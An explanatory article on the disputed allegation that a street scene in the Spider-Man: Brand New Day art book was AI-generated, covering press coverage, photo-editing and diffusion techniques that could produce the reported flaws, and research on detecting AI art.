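*Spider-Man: Brand New Day – The Art of the Movie* went on sale in the United States on Tuesday, August 18, 2026. Two days later, an art-book reviewer alleged that "Big City, Little Spider", a New York street scene that the book credits to Scott McInnes, looked AI-generated. By August 22, several news sites were treating the allegation as fact, and one headline wrongly said that Marvel had confirmed it. The most detailed reply came from an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to have designed the book. This person defended the book but said that some freelancers on the film had used AI.

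### The first posts

The first people to write about the book raised no concerns about AI. AIPT's reviewer, who saw it before its release, praised its panoramic views of New York without mentioning AI. On August 18 GamesRadar+ reported that a Reddit user who already had a copy had complained that the book left out the film's ending.

The allegation began with a reviewer who posts on Reddit and X as TheArtbookCollector. On August 20 they wrote on X that they had glanced over the picture at first, which they called a mistake, and had since spoken to several artists. "In my opinion it looks like it was made using AI," they wrote in the post, which Kotaku reproduced. None of the press reports names the artists or gives their reasons.

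The Direct published the earliest known press report at 00:57 UTC on August 21 (the evening of August 20 in New York). Other sites followed later that day. Comic Basics and *Spider-Man: Brand New Day indigna a los fans por usar IA* (2026), an article on the Spanish site CulturaOcio, relied at least partly on The Direct. Users on X shared the picture and suggested which details to look at.

Gizmodo described general confusion about why anyone would need AI to picture New York, and a fan quoted by GamesRadar+ joked that photographs of the city are "extremely rare". The joke has a point, but it does not clearly count against McInnes. If photographs of New York are easy to find, an artist has less need of AI and can build the street from them instead. Mistakes in that kind of work are the main explanation for the flaws other than AI.

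### The picture and its reported flaws

"Big City, Little Spider" shows Spider-Man against the huge expanse of New York, according to Veja's *Marvel é criticada por suposto uso de IA em arte*, a Brazilian report. All the complaints are about the city around him:

- Two taxis in the middle of the street, traveling in different directions, seem to warp into each other, according to The Direct. Kotaku described one splotchy, half-formed taxi in the center of the page, and Wilding described the remnants of one.
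- Some buildings look warped. Kotaku thought one of them seemed to be folding in on itself, and Fear noticed windows in places that make no sense.
- The fire escape on the building at the left is distorted. Its steps merge, in Wilding's description, and Fear wrote that the fire escapes lead nowhere.
- The traffic lights are misshapen.
- A shop sign reads "DEII" where it should read "DELI".

This list probably contains fewer distinct complaints than it appears to. The three descriptions of the taxis seem to refer to the same spot, as do most of the remarks about the fire escapes. The reviewer's Reddit post, as quoted by GamesRadar+, mentioned only the buildings and taxis. Other people added the traffic lights and the sign after the picture had become notorious. They may well have been right, but they already suspected the picture when they examined it, and that kind of scrutiny would find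 faults in most street scenes by concept artists.

Writers disagreed about how obvious the flaws were. Kotaku called the picture a completely garbled mess. Fear was just as sure that it came from AI but thought it looked innocuous at first glance. Fear's description fits the evidence better, since an experienced reviewer of art books had missed the flaws. The people who checked the book could have missed them too, which matters when judging their work.

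Artists disagreed about the cause. Those who spoke to TheArtbookCollector helped persuade the reviewer that the picture looked like AI, but Wilding reported that many others thought one of Photoshop's automatic fill tools could have produced the same effect. The Direct blamed AI and explained the fire escape as a glitch that occurs when a system "struggles to fill missing pixels", a description that also fits errors made by Photoshop's content-aware fill.

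### One picture among hundreds

The allegation was limited to one image from the start. TheArtbookCollector wrote on Reddit that it was the only image in the book to raise "big red flags", and disagreed with people who claimed to have found more. The Direct looked through the rest of the concept art and reached the same conclusion. Wilding pointed out that the book contains hundreds of pieces.

GamesRadar+ slightly overstated the case when it wrote that no other image in the book faced such allegations, because the Reddit post it quoted mentions people who were accusing other images. Those claims did not spread, and nobody in the press repeated a specific accusation against another page. The allegation did not extend to any part of the finished film.

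One fan told GamesRadar+'s readers that because the book showed AI in one image by one artist, it was "probably just This Guy and not a widespread thing". This assumes McInnes used AI, which nobody has established. It is also a weak argument about the rest of the production. The fan acknowledged that many pictures made for a film never reach the book. And if the people compiling the book removed AI art beforehand, as the Reddit user who claimed to have designed it later said, the book would appear free of AI art however many artists had used AI.

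TheArtbookCollector noticed another problem, which got much less attention: a different piece in the book still had stock-photo watermarks on it. Companies that license photographs print these marks across their free previews, so that nobody can use a picture without paying. A watermark in a finished piece suggests that the artist pasted in a preview and never replaced or cleaned it. (Image generators sometimes produce garbled watermarks too, having learned them from their training pictures, but the reviewer was looking for AI and did not count this piece as suspect.)

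If the reviewer is right, at least one artist in the book was photobashing fairly carelessly. That makes a photobashing accident in "Big City, Little Spider" only slightly easier to believe, because the reports do not identify the artist behind the watermarked piece. The watermarks also show that the book's checks had gaps. Someone looking for signs of AI might not care about a watermark, but it is much easier to spot than a bent fire escape.

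### StingRe's account

A Reddit user called StingRe claimed to have done the book's layout and design. Gizmodo gave the fullest report of StingRe's comments, some of which StingRe later deleted. Nobody has publicly confirmed who StingRe is or what they did on the book.

StingRe said that, to the best of their knowledge, the book contained no AI art. Marvel's visual development team had supplied the pictures. StingRe had heard that some freelancers used AI to fill in backgrounds, but said that any art flagged for this either never reached them or was removed from the layout. They added that Ryan Meinerding, the head of the department, was "very strict" about checking every page for AI, but conceded that some AI art could have been missed.

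StingRe also guessed that the artist might have used a photograph with a watermark between two taxis and removed the mark with content-aware fill, which joined the taxis together. Whatever the explanation, StingRe held the artist responsible. Citing ownership and the terms of artists' contracts, they said that Marvel and Disney did not want to publish AI images, and that anyone who took a shortcut was making a personal decision.

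Even if StingRe is genuine, some of these statements deserve more trust than others. A layout designer would know which files arrived and which pages changed, and might well know how Meinerding went through the proofs. They would know much less about how a freelancer had painted a street months or years earlier, and StingRe presented the story about the watermark as speculation. StingRe's remark about freelancers was secondhand. A designer would see Disney's rules for the book, but not necessarily what supervisors tolerated during production.

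The remark about freelancers is nevertheless the most important part of the account. Apart from StingRe, the people accusing McInnes had only the picture as evidence. StingRe claimed to know that artists on this film had used AI, specifically in backgrounds, where all the reported flaws in "Big City, Little Spider" are. The remark does not show that McInnes was one of those artists, but it makes the allegation more plausible than it would be if everyone on the film had avoided AI, and it came from someone who was trying to defend the book.

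StingRe's account is worth taking fairly seriously, because someone inventing a story to protect Marvel would have had little reason to mention freelancers using AI or to admit that the checks might have failed. The deleted comments do not settle whether StingRe is genuine, since a real designer might have deleted them after remembering a confidentiality agreement, and an impostor for fear of being caught. The anonymous allegation from April about AI in other Marvel departments only loosely supports the account.

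The reported checks would not have caught everything. StingRe said that flagged art was removed but did not explain how it was flagged. If artists had to declare their use of AI, anyone could have avoided the check by keeping quiet. If Meinerding looked for AI himself, he would have caught the obvious cases but missed pictures that looked fine at normal size, as this one did to at least one experienced reader. He might also have noticed the taxis, taken them for an ordinary Photoshop error and let the picture through. Its passing the checks is therefore weak evidence that it is free of AI.

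The account became more reassuring as other sites repeated it. According to Gameliner's Dutch version, StingRe was a producer of the book, somebody had scanned all of the artwork for AI in advance, and Meinerding had personally rejected all the AI images that freelancers submitted. It omits the admission that one might have slipped through. Gizmodo's version is more reliable because it quotes StingRe and includes the less flattering details.

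### From "in my opinion" to "Marvel confirms"

On August 21, Kotaku stated as fact what its main source, a post it reproduced, had called an opinion. Its headline said that the art book included an AI-generated image, and the article said that the book "quite blatantly" featured AI artwork.

A day later, the Argentine news site Infobae published the most misleading headline, *Marvel confirma que usó IA generativa en la producción* (2026), which said Marvel had confirmed using generative AI on the film. The article contains no statement from Marvel. Infobae refers to the art book and The Direct's report on it, and treats the picture's presence in an official book as confirmation, but its inclusion shows only that Marvel was willing to print it. Infobae also wrote of "some" sketches and concept art, although the reviewer and The Direct had found one suspect picture. It did say that nobody had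 shown the film itself to be made with AI.

| Outlet | How it presented the claim | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Kotaku | Fact: the book includes an AI-generated image | The picture and TheArtbookCollector's post |
| CulturaOcio | Fact in the headline, "clear signs" in the text | The picture and The Direct |
| Infobae | Fact: Marvel "confirms" AI use | The art book and The Direct |
| The Direct | "Seemingly" in the text, "caught using AI" in the page's summary | Its own look at the book |
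| Comic Basics | "Suspected" | The Direct |
| Wilding | "Alleged" | The picture, with the Photoshop explanation |
| GamesRadar+ | "Alleged" | TheArtbookCollector's Reddit post |
| Veja | "Supposed" use | The picture, noting that Marvel had confirmed nothing |

The confident outlets had no better evidence than the cautious ones. All of them worked from the same page of the book, and several from the same article about it, so the number of headlines doesn't strengthen the case against McInnes. Veja was the most accurate, saying that the image alone makes it hard to tell whether AI was involved or a person had made a mistake.

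Some articles also used the allegation to explain the April layoffs. Kotaku suggested that Disney had dismissed Marvel's concept artists to save money by generating pictures instead. One disputed street scene, which probably predates the layoffs, is weak evidence for this. Kotaku and Gameliner also attributed all of Disney's April job cuts to Marvel.

On August 20, the person who started the argument said only how the Spider-Man picture looked to them. By August 23, some people were using the picture as a precedent. An X user whose post Foley reproduced wrote that *Masters of the Universe* had used AI in its art "just like spiderman did".

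### Marvel, Sony and McInnes

Marvel, the book's publisher, probably never replied. On the afternoon of August 21, New York time, Comic Basics reported that the publisher had "come forward" to explain the picture as the result of the cloning tool and photobashing. That would be an official denial, but no other outlet is known to have carried such a statement. GamesRadar+ asked Marvel Comics for comment and reported no answer, and Gizmodo wrote that Disney did not appear to have commented.

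Comic Basics was most likely describing StingRe. Its headline attributed the response to "the people who made it", which fits a designer at least as well as a company. Wilding's article, which appeared within about half an hour of the Comic Basics report, mentions an explanation from someone claiming to have worked on the book. Gameliner had changed StingRe's role from designer to producer, and "publisher" would exaggerate it further.

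The match is not perfect, because Gizmodo's account of StingRe's theory concerns the fill tool, while Comic Basics named cloning and photobashing. StingRe may have mentioned all of these in different comments, some now deleted, or Comic Basics may have had another source. But without a named spokesperson or a published statement, the Comic Basics report is not good evidence that Marvel denied anything.

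GamesRadar+ also contacted Sony but had received no answer when it published its article. Gizmodo asked Meinerding, whose account would matter more than anyone's except McInnes's, and said it would add any response. Its article still had none on December 2, 2026, and no other statement from Marvel or Meinerding was known by then. The August reports do not mention a recall or a corrected printing of the book.

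Marvel had handled the *Fantastic Four* poster differently, denying the use of AI on the day the accusation appeared. The contrast might mean that it could not make the same denial this time. If StingRe was right about the freelancers, saying that nobody had used AI would have been false for the production as a whole, and risky even for this one picture unless McInnes could explain how it was made. Alternatively, Marvel may have chosen to wait for the story to fade, since the earlier denial had convinced few people and the film had already passed $2 billion at the box office.

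None of the reports quotes McInnes, and neither GamesRadar+ nor Gizmodo mentions trying to reach the artist. Freelancers often sign agreements that stop them from discussing their work on a film, so McInnes may not have been free to answer. The Direct nevertheless listed the artist's earlier jobs, including *Morbius* and *Bridgerton*, in an article about the untested allegation.

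## How a picture can end up with merging taxis

At least five ways of making a picture can leave two taxis fused in the middle of a street. An artist can join photographs badly, or let Photoshop fill a gap by copying from the rest of the picture. A diffusion model, the common kind of image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, can make the same mistake when it fills a selected area, or when it makes, reworks or enlarges a whole image. The artist can also paste in a stock photo without knowing that AI made it. Scott McInnes, whom the book credits with "Big City, Little Spider", has not publicly explained how he made it, and the claim that he used AI remains an allegation.

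### Photobashing and the clone stamp

To photobash a street, an artist usually starts with one photograph that has a useful viewpoint and adds buildings, cars and signs cut from others. The artist puts each addition on its own layer and resizes and skews it until its perspective matches the main photograph's. The artist then hides the unwanted parts with a mask, which sets how much of the layer shows at each point, before matching the colors and painting over the joins.

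Two taxis can merge during masking if the mask fades out halfway along one and another lies on the layer below, so that the second shows through where the first disappears. Most New York taxis are the same yellow, so the join is easy to miss at normal size. Skewing a building too far bends its windows, and laying one façade over another can leave a stray window from the lower layer. Even an unedited source photo can contain half a car if it is a phone panorama, because the phone joins several exposures and traffic moves between them.

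The clone stamp has its own typical errors. The artist marks a point to copy from and paints somewhere else, and the brush copies pixels from a fixed distance and direction away. If the artist covers a pedestrian with asphalt copied from beside a taxi, a stroke that runs a little too long also copies the edge of the taxi.

Barnes, Goldman and colleagues (2011) point out in *The PatchMatch Randomized Matching Algorithm for Image Manipulation* that removing an object this way duplicates large connected areas of the picture. A bad clone stroke should therefore have a matching original nearby. None of the published descriptions of McInnes's picture mentions repeated details, though people looking for signs of AI may not have checked for them.

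Comic Basics named these two methods when it reported a reply from the book's makers. Hurried photo editing may also explain the flaws in Marvel's *Fantastic Four* poster.

The shop sign that reads "DEII" is harder to explain, because a photograph of a real deli would show the word spelled correctly. But the edge of a mask or a short clone stroke could hide the foot of the L in "DELI", leaving an I. An artist lettering a tiny sign by hand might also leave the foot out.

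Viewers have mistaken handmade lettering for AI in at least one other film. A meme in *The Devil Wears Prada 2* shows the magazine editor Miranda Priestly working in a fast-food restaurant, with the blurred, distorted letters that people associate with image generators. Creative Bloq's *How a Devil Wears Prada 2 artist nailed AI slop* reports that the artist Alexis Franklin made it by hand in Procreate and Photoshop. The example shows that distorted letters do not require AI, but it is little guide to how often they appear in careful work, because the filmmakers had asked for a crude-looking meme and Franklin wanted it to look doctored.

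### Content-aware fill

Content-aware fill automates the copying. The user selects what to remove, and Adobe recommends expanding the selection by a few pixels (8 in its example) to include a thin border of background. A green overlay shows the sampling area, the part of the picture Photoshop will copy from. The user can adjust this area before applying the fill.

The software then looks for a similar piece elsewhere in the picture to match each part of the gap. It compares patches, which are overlapping squares of perhaps 7 by 7 pixels, with one around every pixel. Checking every possible match would take far too long. A gap of 100,000 pixels in a picture of 10 million would require about a trillion comparisons, and the software has to repeat the search several times.

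Barnes, Shechtman and colleagues (2009), in *PatchMatch*, made the search 20 to 100 times faster than the best earlier methods. Their algorithm settles for a good match instead of the best one, and finds it in three steps:

1. **Random guesses.** The program pairs every patch in the gap with a random place in the sampling area. Nearly all these pairings are bad, but there are so many of them that a few are good by luck.
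2. **Spreading good matches.** The program goes through the patches from left to right and top to bottom. At each one it also tries the matches of the neighbors to the left and above, shifted by one pixel, and keeps whichever is closest in color. If one patch of asphalt has a good match, the asphalt next to that match will probably suit the next patch. A single lucky guess can spread across a whole stretch of road in one pass. The following pass runs in the opposite direction.
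3. **Random search.** The program then tries random places around each patch's current match, first far away and then closer and closer.

The places it tries in the random search follow a formula:

*uᵢ = v + w · αⁱ · Rᵢ*

Here *v* is the position of the current match, *uᵢ* is the new position to try, and *i* counts the tries from 0. The largest search distance is *w*, normally the longer side of the picture, and *α* is the fraction by which the distance shrinks each time, usually one half. *Rᵢ* is a pair of random numbers between −1 and 1, one horizontal and one vertical. In a picture 4,000 pixels wide, the program looks up to 4,000 pixels away, then 2,000, then 1,000, and stops after twelve tries, when the distance falls below one pixel. It can replace a poor match by searching far away, then refine a good one by searching nearby. Barnes and colleagues found that four or five passes over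 the picture were usually enough.

PatchMatch only finds the matches. *PatchMatch* (Barnes, 2011), a doctoral thesis on the algorithm, describes how a program uses them to fill the gap. The program first fills the gap with a smooth blend of the colors around its edge. It finds matches for this blurry filling, copies them in, and averages the colors where the copied patches overlap. Then it searches again, using the improved filling. It starts with a small, coarse version of the picture and works up to full size. Adobe built the method into Photoshop CS5 in 2010 as content-aware fill, though the current version may differ in detail.

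A patch of 7 by 7 pixels can match a bit of yellow paint next to a dark edge, but nothing in the procedure represents a taxi as a single object with two ends. Barnes acknowledges that even the best methods of the time could go wrong where a straight line crosses the gap, and that extreme edits sometimes left "ghosting", a faint doubling of shapes. To fix broken lines, he let the user draw guides across the gap. A writer for Amateur Photographer had a similar problem when removing a poster from a museum front in Venice, and had to switch one setting to "None" to keep the window lines rigid. That setting was probably the one that lets the software rotate what it copies.

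Repeated structures can make the job easier. In one of Barnes's examples, the software removes a post cleanly, which he attributes to the many repeating patterns in the photograph. A fire escape also repeats from floor to floor, but when the street is seen at an angle, each flight appears at a slightly different size and slope. A piece copied from one floor may not meet the landing on the next, leaving steps that run together or stop in midair.

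### Testing the watermark explanation

Gizmodo reported that StingRe, the Reddit user who claimed to have designed the book, guessed that the artist had removed a watermark with content-aware fill, and that the tool had joined the taxis by pulling in the nearest pixels.

Removing a watermark can merge two taxis if the selection covers their edges. Suppose a stock photo shows one taxi driving toward the camera and another driving away, with the agency's mark printed over the narrow strip of road between them. The artist selects the mark with a small margin that includes the near edges of both taxis. This deletes the only pixels showing where each taxi ends. The gap now has yellow on both sides, so the software's initial smooth blend is yellow too. That blend matches best with other yellow patches, and each further round strengthens the match. The software ends up filling the gap with continuous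 bodywork from one taxi to the other.

The software looks for the most similar pixels, which aren't necessarily the nearest. If the most similar pixels are on the taxis themselves, the result is the same as if it had used the nearest ones. If the selection had left a thin line of asphalt beside each taxi, the blend would have started out gray, and the taxis would probably have stayed apart.

GamesRadar+ mentioned stock watermarks on another piece in the book, so it is also plausible that an artist on the film worked from a watermarked photo. Many agencies repeat their mark across the whole preview, and removing several marks might also have damaged the buildings and the fire escape. If so, the damaged spots should follow the regular spacing of an agency's watermark. None of the published reports describes anyone checking this.

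Software could look for copied areas too. Barnes and colleagues showed that PatchMatch can expose clone-stamp edits by searching for several matches to each patch within the same picture. A large area whose matches are all shifted by the same amount is probably a copy. They thought the method might also detect automatic fills but had not shown this, and it worked poorly with JPEG compression. A scan of a printed page would be even harder to analyze. McInnes's layered Photoshop file, if it exists, would be much better evidence.

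The error was also easy to fix, which counts against StingRe's theory. Barnes notes that rerunning the fill with different random guesses takes seconds and gives a different result. The theory therefore works only if the artist did not notice the taxis or did not care, which is quite believable for concept art. It is a reasonable explanation of the taxis, but it remains a guess, and it explains the traffic lights and the deli sign only if there were watermarks over them too.

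### Generative fill

Generative fill also begins with the user selecting an area, but the user can type what should appear there. Adobe introduced it in 2023, using its own diffusion model, Firefly.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to existing pictures, a little at a time, until only noise is left. They train a neural network to estimate the noise at every stage. To produce a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats this, often 20 to 50 times. The early steps determine the layout, such as where the road meets the buildings, and later steps fill in edges and textures. The user's written description steers the estimates toward pictures that fit it.

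Filling a gap requires an extra operation, because the rest of the picture has to stay as it is. RePaint, a method that Andreas Lugmayr and colleagues published in 2022, combines old and new pixels after every step:

*xₜ₋₁ = m ⊙ xₜ₋₁(known) + (1 − m) ⊙ xₜ₋₁(generated)*

*t* is the number of steps that remain, so *xₜ₋₁* is the whole picture after the next step. The mask *m* is 1 at every pixel the user wants to keep and 0 at every pixel in the gap, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. *xₜ₋₁(known)* is the original picture with noise added to match the current stage, and *xₜ₋₁(generated)* is the model's output after removing noise. On a taxi outside the selection, *m* is 1, so the second half of the formula is zero and the original pixel stays. Inside the gap, *m* is 0, so the formula uses only the generated pixel. After the last step, the known part has no added noise and matches the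 original picture.

With this simple blending, the filled gap can fail to match the rest of the picture, because the program adds noise to the known pixels without regard to what the model is producing in the gap. Lugmayr and colleagues found that the filling often had the right texture but made no sense as part of the scene. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the gap filled with matching fur that did not form the missing part of the animal. Yellow bodywork that belongs to no particular taxi would be the same kind of error. As a remedy, they added some noise back and repeated each stage several times, which gives the two parts more chances to fit together. Many commercial tools instead use models trained specifically to fill gaps, which make this mistake less often.

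Content-aware fill copies pixels from elsewhere in the photo, a method that *Patch match*, a chapter of an online textbook on computational photography, describes as limited to what the photo already contains. Generative fill uses a diffusion model, which can produce a plausible building behind a removed sign but can also produce the wrong one. It may therefore leave an object with no original anywhere in the picture, such as a taxi with one end missing. Early versions of the tool also produced at most 1,024 pixels on each side and stretched the result to cover larger selections, which made them look soft.

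Errors from generative fill should stay inside the areas the artist selected. The reported flaws are scattered across the street, so the artist would have had to use the tool several times or select most of the picture. StingRe's remark about freelancers using AI for backgrounds could describe this kind of use, though nobody has shown that McInnes was one of them.

Photoshop also has a Remove tool, a brush that erases objects and fills the space behind them. Since late 2024, its automatic mode has been able to use generative AI, so someone who brushed out a watermark in 2025 might have used a diffusion model while believing they were doing ordinary retouching.

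### Whole images, reworked images and enlargements

A diffusion model can make an entire street scene from a written description or rework an existing picture. To rework an artist's sketch or photobash, the program adds enough noise to hide it partly, then removes the noise in steps. If it adds only a little noise, the composition survives and the model replaces only the fine detail, but with more noise it can also change buildings and vehicles.

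Light reworking by a model fits the published descriptions of "Big City, Little Spider" quite well. If a person had planned the street and a model had redone only its surfaces, the picture would look innocuous at first glance, as it did to Fear. But hurried photobashing also looks fine from a distance, so we can't tell the two methods apart from that first impression.

AI enlargement is a milder form of the same process. Ordinary enlargement estimates the missing pixels from their neighbors, which gives a blurry result. AI enlargement adds detail that looks sharp but may be wrong, so a few blurred pixels on a distant wall can turn into a crooked window. Similarly, if the foot of the L in "DELI" is only a faint smudge, the software may draw the L as a crisp I.

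Someone may enlarge a picture to print it. At 300 pixels per inch, a common standard for art books, an image 1,920 pixels wide covers only 6.4 inches. The artist might enlarge it, or someone preparing the book might do so long after the artist had finished. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone enlarged McInnes's picture, and enlargement alone is unlikely to join two taxis that were clearly separate in the original, unless they were very small.

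### Why lettering and fire escapes went wrong

Older diffusion models were bad at small details partly because they worked on compressed pictures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model from 2022, compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels into a single cell and removes noise from the cells. A letter 10 pixels high is barely taller than one cell, so the compressed picture has little detail to distinguish an L from an I. Training did not help much, because a wrong letter on a distant sign changes only a few pixels and adds almost nothing to the measured error.

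Spelling was a separate problem. Many early models received the user's description as whole words or chunks of words, without the individual letters, so a model could learn what a deli looks like without learning how to spell "deli". When a background sign wasn't in the description, the model had no text to work from and produced shapes that resembled letters.

A fire escape is difficult for an image model because its parts have to connect over a distance. Each flight of steps must run from one landing to another, and the railings have to follow. A model can get the look of black metal bars right in each small area and still join bars to the wrong flight. Rows of windows and the lamps in a traffic light cause similar problems, as fingers did in early AI pictures.

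Newer models are much better at all of this. By late 2025, the leading ones, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, could spell signs and whole paragraphs correctly most of the time. In 2026, top models rarely misspell a sign in the foreground. Errors are still more common in tiny background lettering, crowded streets and places where similar objects overlap. Cheaper and older models, which many people still use, make more errors.

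However, the relevant models are probably older than those of 2026. If the picture helped to plan the film's sets, McInnes made it before filming began in August 2025. Errors that would be surprising from a new model were still fairly common in the tools artists had then.

### Stock photos made with AI

An artist can also put AI imagery into a picture without using an AI tool. Stock agencies sell millions of pictures, some of them made by image generators. An artist might license what looks like a photograph of a New York street and paste it into a photobash, along with any mistakes the generator made.

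Something like this happened to the publisher Tor Books in November 2022, when it revealed the cover of *Fractal Noise*, a science fiction novel by Christopher Paolini, and readers objected that it included an AI-generated picture. Someone had made the picture with Midjourney and uploaded it to the stock agency Shutterstock, according to Publishers Weekly. Tor said in December that it had licensed the picture from a reputable agency and had not known that AI might have created it. An in-house designer had used it in the cover, and Paolini had then seen the design for approval. Tor kept the cover because of "production constraints", and angry readers gave the book bad reviews on Goodreads.

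That explanation was less convincing the second time. In January 2024 Tor's romance imprint, Bramble, published *Gothikana* by RuNyx. On February 9 a BookTok influencer, @emmaskies, identified two Adobe Stock images on the cover. Both had "Generative AI" in their titles, and Adobe's site marked them as made with AI. Bramble did not respond to Publishers Weekly before its article appeared. Bloomsbury had already said its designers did not know that the wolf on the British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's *House of Earth and Blood* was made with AI, although Adobe's site had labeled that image too.

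These cases show that a professional designer can use an AI picture without meaning to, or at least without checking. Others can find out by matching the finished work to the stock image, which usually remains on sale. Nobody is known to have found a stock image that matches the taxis in "Big City, Little Spider". An AI stock image could still explain McInnes's picture, but real photographs of New York streets are so easy to get that there is no particular reason to expect one.

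### The reported flaws and their possible causes

The table below compares the flaws that The Direct, Fear and others reported with the five ways of working. The ratings are judgments based on how each technique works and on published descriptions of the picture, not on an examination of the original file. "AI image" means a whole image that a diffusion model made, reworked or enlarged. The ratings for AI-made stock assume that the pasted photo covered the part of the street in question.

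| Reported flaw | Photobashing and clone stamp | Content-aware fill | Generative fill | AI image | AI-made stock photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis merge or look half-formed | Easily, through a faded mask or a long stroke | Easily, if the gap touched both taxis | Easily | Easily, but hardly through enlargement alone | Easily |
| Buildings warp or fold | Fairly well, through too much skewing | Less well, because it damages small areas | Easily | Easily | Easily |
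| Windows in senseless places | Easily, where façades overlap | Easily | Easily | Easily | Easily |
| Fire-escape steps merge or lead nowhere | Fairly well, if a copied flight misses its landing | Easily, where lines cross the gap | Easily | Easily | Easily |
| Misshapen traffic lights | Less well | Less well | Easily | Easily | Easily |
| "DEII" for "DELI" | Less well, through a lost stroke | Less well, through a lost stroke | Fairly well | Easily in older models and enlargements | Easily if an older model made it |

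Copying easily explains the taxis, the windows and the fire escape. It explains the traffic lights and the sign less well, because an artist working from photographs would start with correct versions of both and would have to introduce the errors. Copying would also require a separate mistake for almost every flaw, whereas one pass through a diffusion model could produce them all.

This is some evidence for the allegation, but less than the table might suggest. A photobashed street can involve dozens of edits, so five or six mistakes in a hurried one would not be unusual. The AI columns also look strong partly because diffusion models can produce almost any visual flaw, so they would have fit a different list of complaints nearly as well.

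## What viewers and software can tell from a finished picture

Viewers and software can rarely tell for certain from a finished picture whether someone used AI to make it. In tests with known answers, ordinary viewers do slightly better than guessing, and trained artists range from no better than chance to about 83% correct. Detection software can outperform all of them on a clean file from an image generator it was trained on, but it often fails when AI made only part of the picture or when someone has printed and scanned it. Critics allege that Scott McInnes used AI in "Big City, Little Spider", but nobody has established this, and the critics have only a printed page to go on, which makes it harder to judge.

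### How well people do

In these tests, the hit rate is the share of AI images that viewers call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human-made images that they call AI. A high hit rate alone is little evidence that viewers can tell the two apart, since someone who called everything AI would have a hit rate of 100%.

In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and more than 11,000 people guessed which were which. The human works ranged from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustration. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the answers and found that people got about 61% right on average, while those who called themselves art experts got 67%. The blog's author had left out AI images with garbled text or malformed hands, so these scores may not apply to pictures with obvious errors.

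People were also 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, whether or not AI had made it. When they explained an answer with words like "generic" or "soulless", that answer was "AI" 78% of the time. The data cannot show whether disliking a picture makes people suspect AI or suspecting AI makes them dislike it, but someone who already finds a picture ugly is probably not a neutral judge of its origin.

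Formal art training gave no clear advantage in an experiment reported in *Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026). The researchers showed 356 people six pairs of pictures, each a real painting and an AI version of it, and asked which was the AI one. People chose correctly 54.9% of the time. The 57 with professional art training scored 52.6%, which is no better than chance. For Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, 67% mistook the real painting for the AI one, perhaps because its smooth surfaces and stiff poses looked artificial.

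Six pairs are too few to show that trained artists are poor judges in general. However, participants also ranked the details they had relied on, and most often put the background last. That may help explain why an experienced reviewer missed the flaws in the Spider-Man picture at first.

Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, also found that art experience made no significant difference. The 137 students in their study did slightly better than chance on 50 pairs of pictures, but each picture was only 200 pixels on each side, too small to inspect a detail such as a fire escape.

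Working artists did better in an earlier, larger test. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, recruited 3,803 professional artists and 13 experts experienced in spotting AI images. Each participant judged 20 images in styles from anime to watercolor. Reid Southen, the concept artist who later suspected that Disney's layoff memo was about AI, is a co-author.

| Who judged | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
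|---|---|---|
| Blog readers (Chen and colleagues) | 58% | 37% |
| General users, nearly all non-artists (Ha and colleagues) | 59% | 41% |
| Professional artists (Ha and colleagues) | 75% | 24% |
| Experts at spotting AI (Ha and colleagues) | 85% | 21% |

The rates from Ha and colleagues leave out "not sure" answers, which probably raises everyone's score a little. Image generators have also improved since then. The experts' mistakes are more relevant here than their scores, because the experts often took a human artist's slip for a sign of AI. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place. The experts treated this as a sign of AI, and only later put it down to an artist not paying attention. Someone who sees two merged taxis can make the same mistake.

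### What an accusation is worth

The chance that a flagged picture really used AI depends on both rates and on how common AI is among the pictures people are checking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of pictures used AI, and that viewers flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pictures, 100 used AI, and viewers flag 80 of them. They also flag 90 of the other 900. Of the 170 flagged pictures, 80 used AI:

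*P(AI | flagged) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%*

*P(AI | flagged)* means the probability that a picture used AI, given that someone flagged it. The flag raises that probability from 10% to 47%, but the accusation is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. These hypothetical viewers also raise fewer false alarms than any group in the table. The probability drops to 26% with the professional artists' actual rates and to 15% with the blog readers' rates.

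If a second viewer with the same invented rates agreed with the first, the 47% would rise to 88%, provided the two made their mistakes independently. Viewers on social media usually don't, so later posts about McInnes's picture may add little evidence to the first.

False alarms also add up when a reader searches a whole book. If a reader wrongly flags only 1% of human-made pictures, and the book contains 200 of them, the reader will wrongly flag two on average and has an 87% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. If the book also contains one picture that used AI, which the reader has an 80% chance of catching, the reader will flag 2.8 pictures on average, and only 0.8 of those flags, or 29%, will be correct.

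TheArtbookCollector seriously suspected only one picture among hundreds, a result a careful reader could easily get from a book made entirely without AI. This does not clear the picture, because the examples use invented rates and treat every flag as equally strong, while a picture with five or six separate flaws deserves more suspicion than one with only a crooked window. We would need to know how often hurried photobashes have that many flaws compared with pictures made with AI, which none of these studies measured.

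No one knows how common AI was in the film's concept art. StingRe's secondhand remark about freelancers would raise an initial estimate, and the reported checks on the book's pages would lower it.

### What detection software can do

An AI detector is usually a neural network trained on pictures labeled as human-made or AI-made. It relies largely on faint patterns in color and texture, so it can flag an image with no visible mistakes. In tests by Ha and colleagues, a commercial detector called Hive caught 97% of AI images and flagged none of the 280 human works. Another, Illuminarty, wrongly flagged 67% of the human works. A screenshot of a detector's result is therefore very weak evidence unless it shows which detector was used.

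Detectors also become outdated. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on human artworks and on images from two older generators. The best one was more than 99% accurate on new images from the same sources. But when tested on 10,000 images from a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the five detectors missed between 43% and 58% of them. False alarm rates stayed between 0.2% and 8.2%. The detectors did worst on pictures in a realist style, missing about two thirds of the AI ones, which is discouraging for film concept art meant to look like photography. Commercial detectors may do better, because companies can retrain them as new generators appear.

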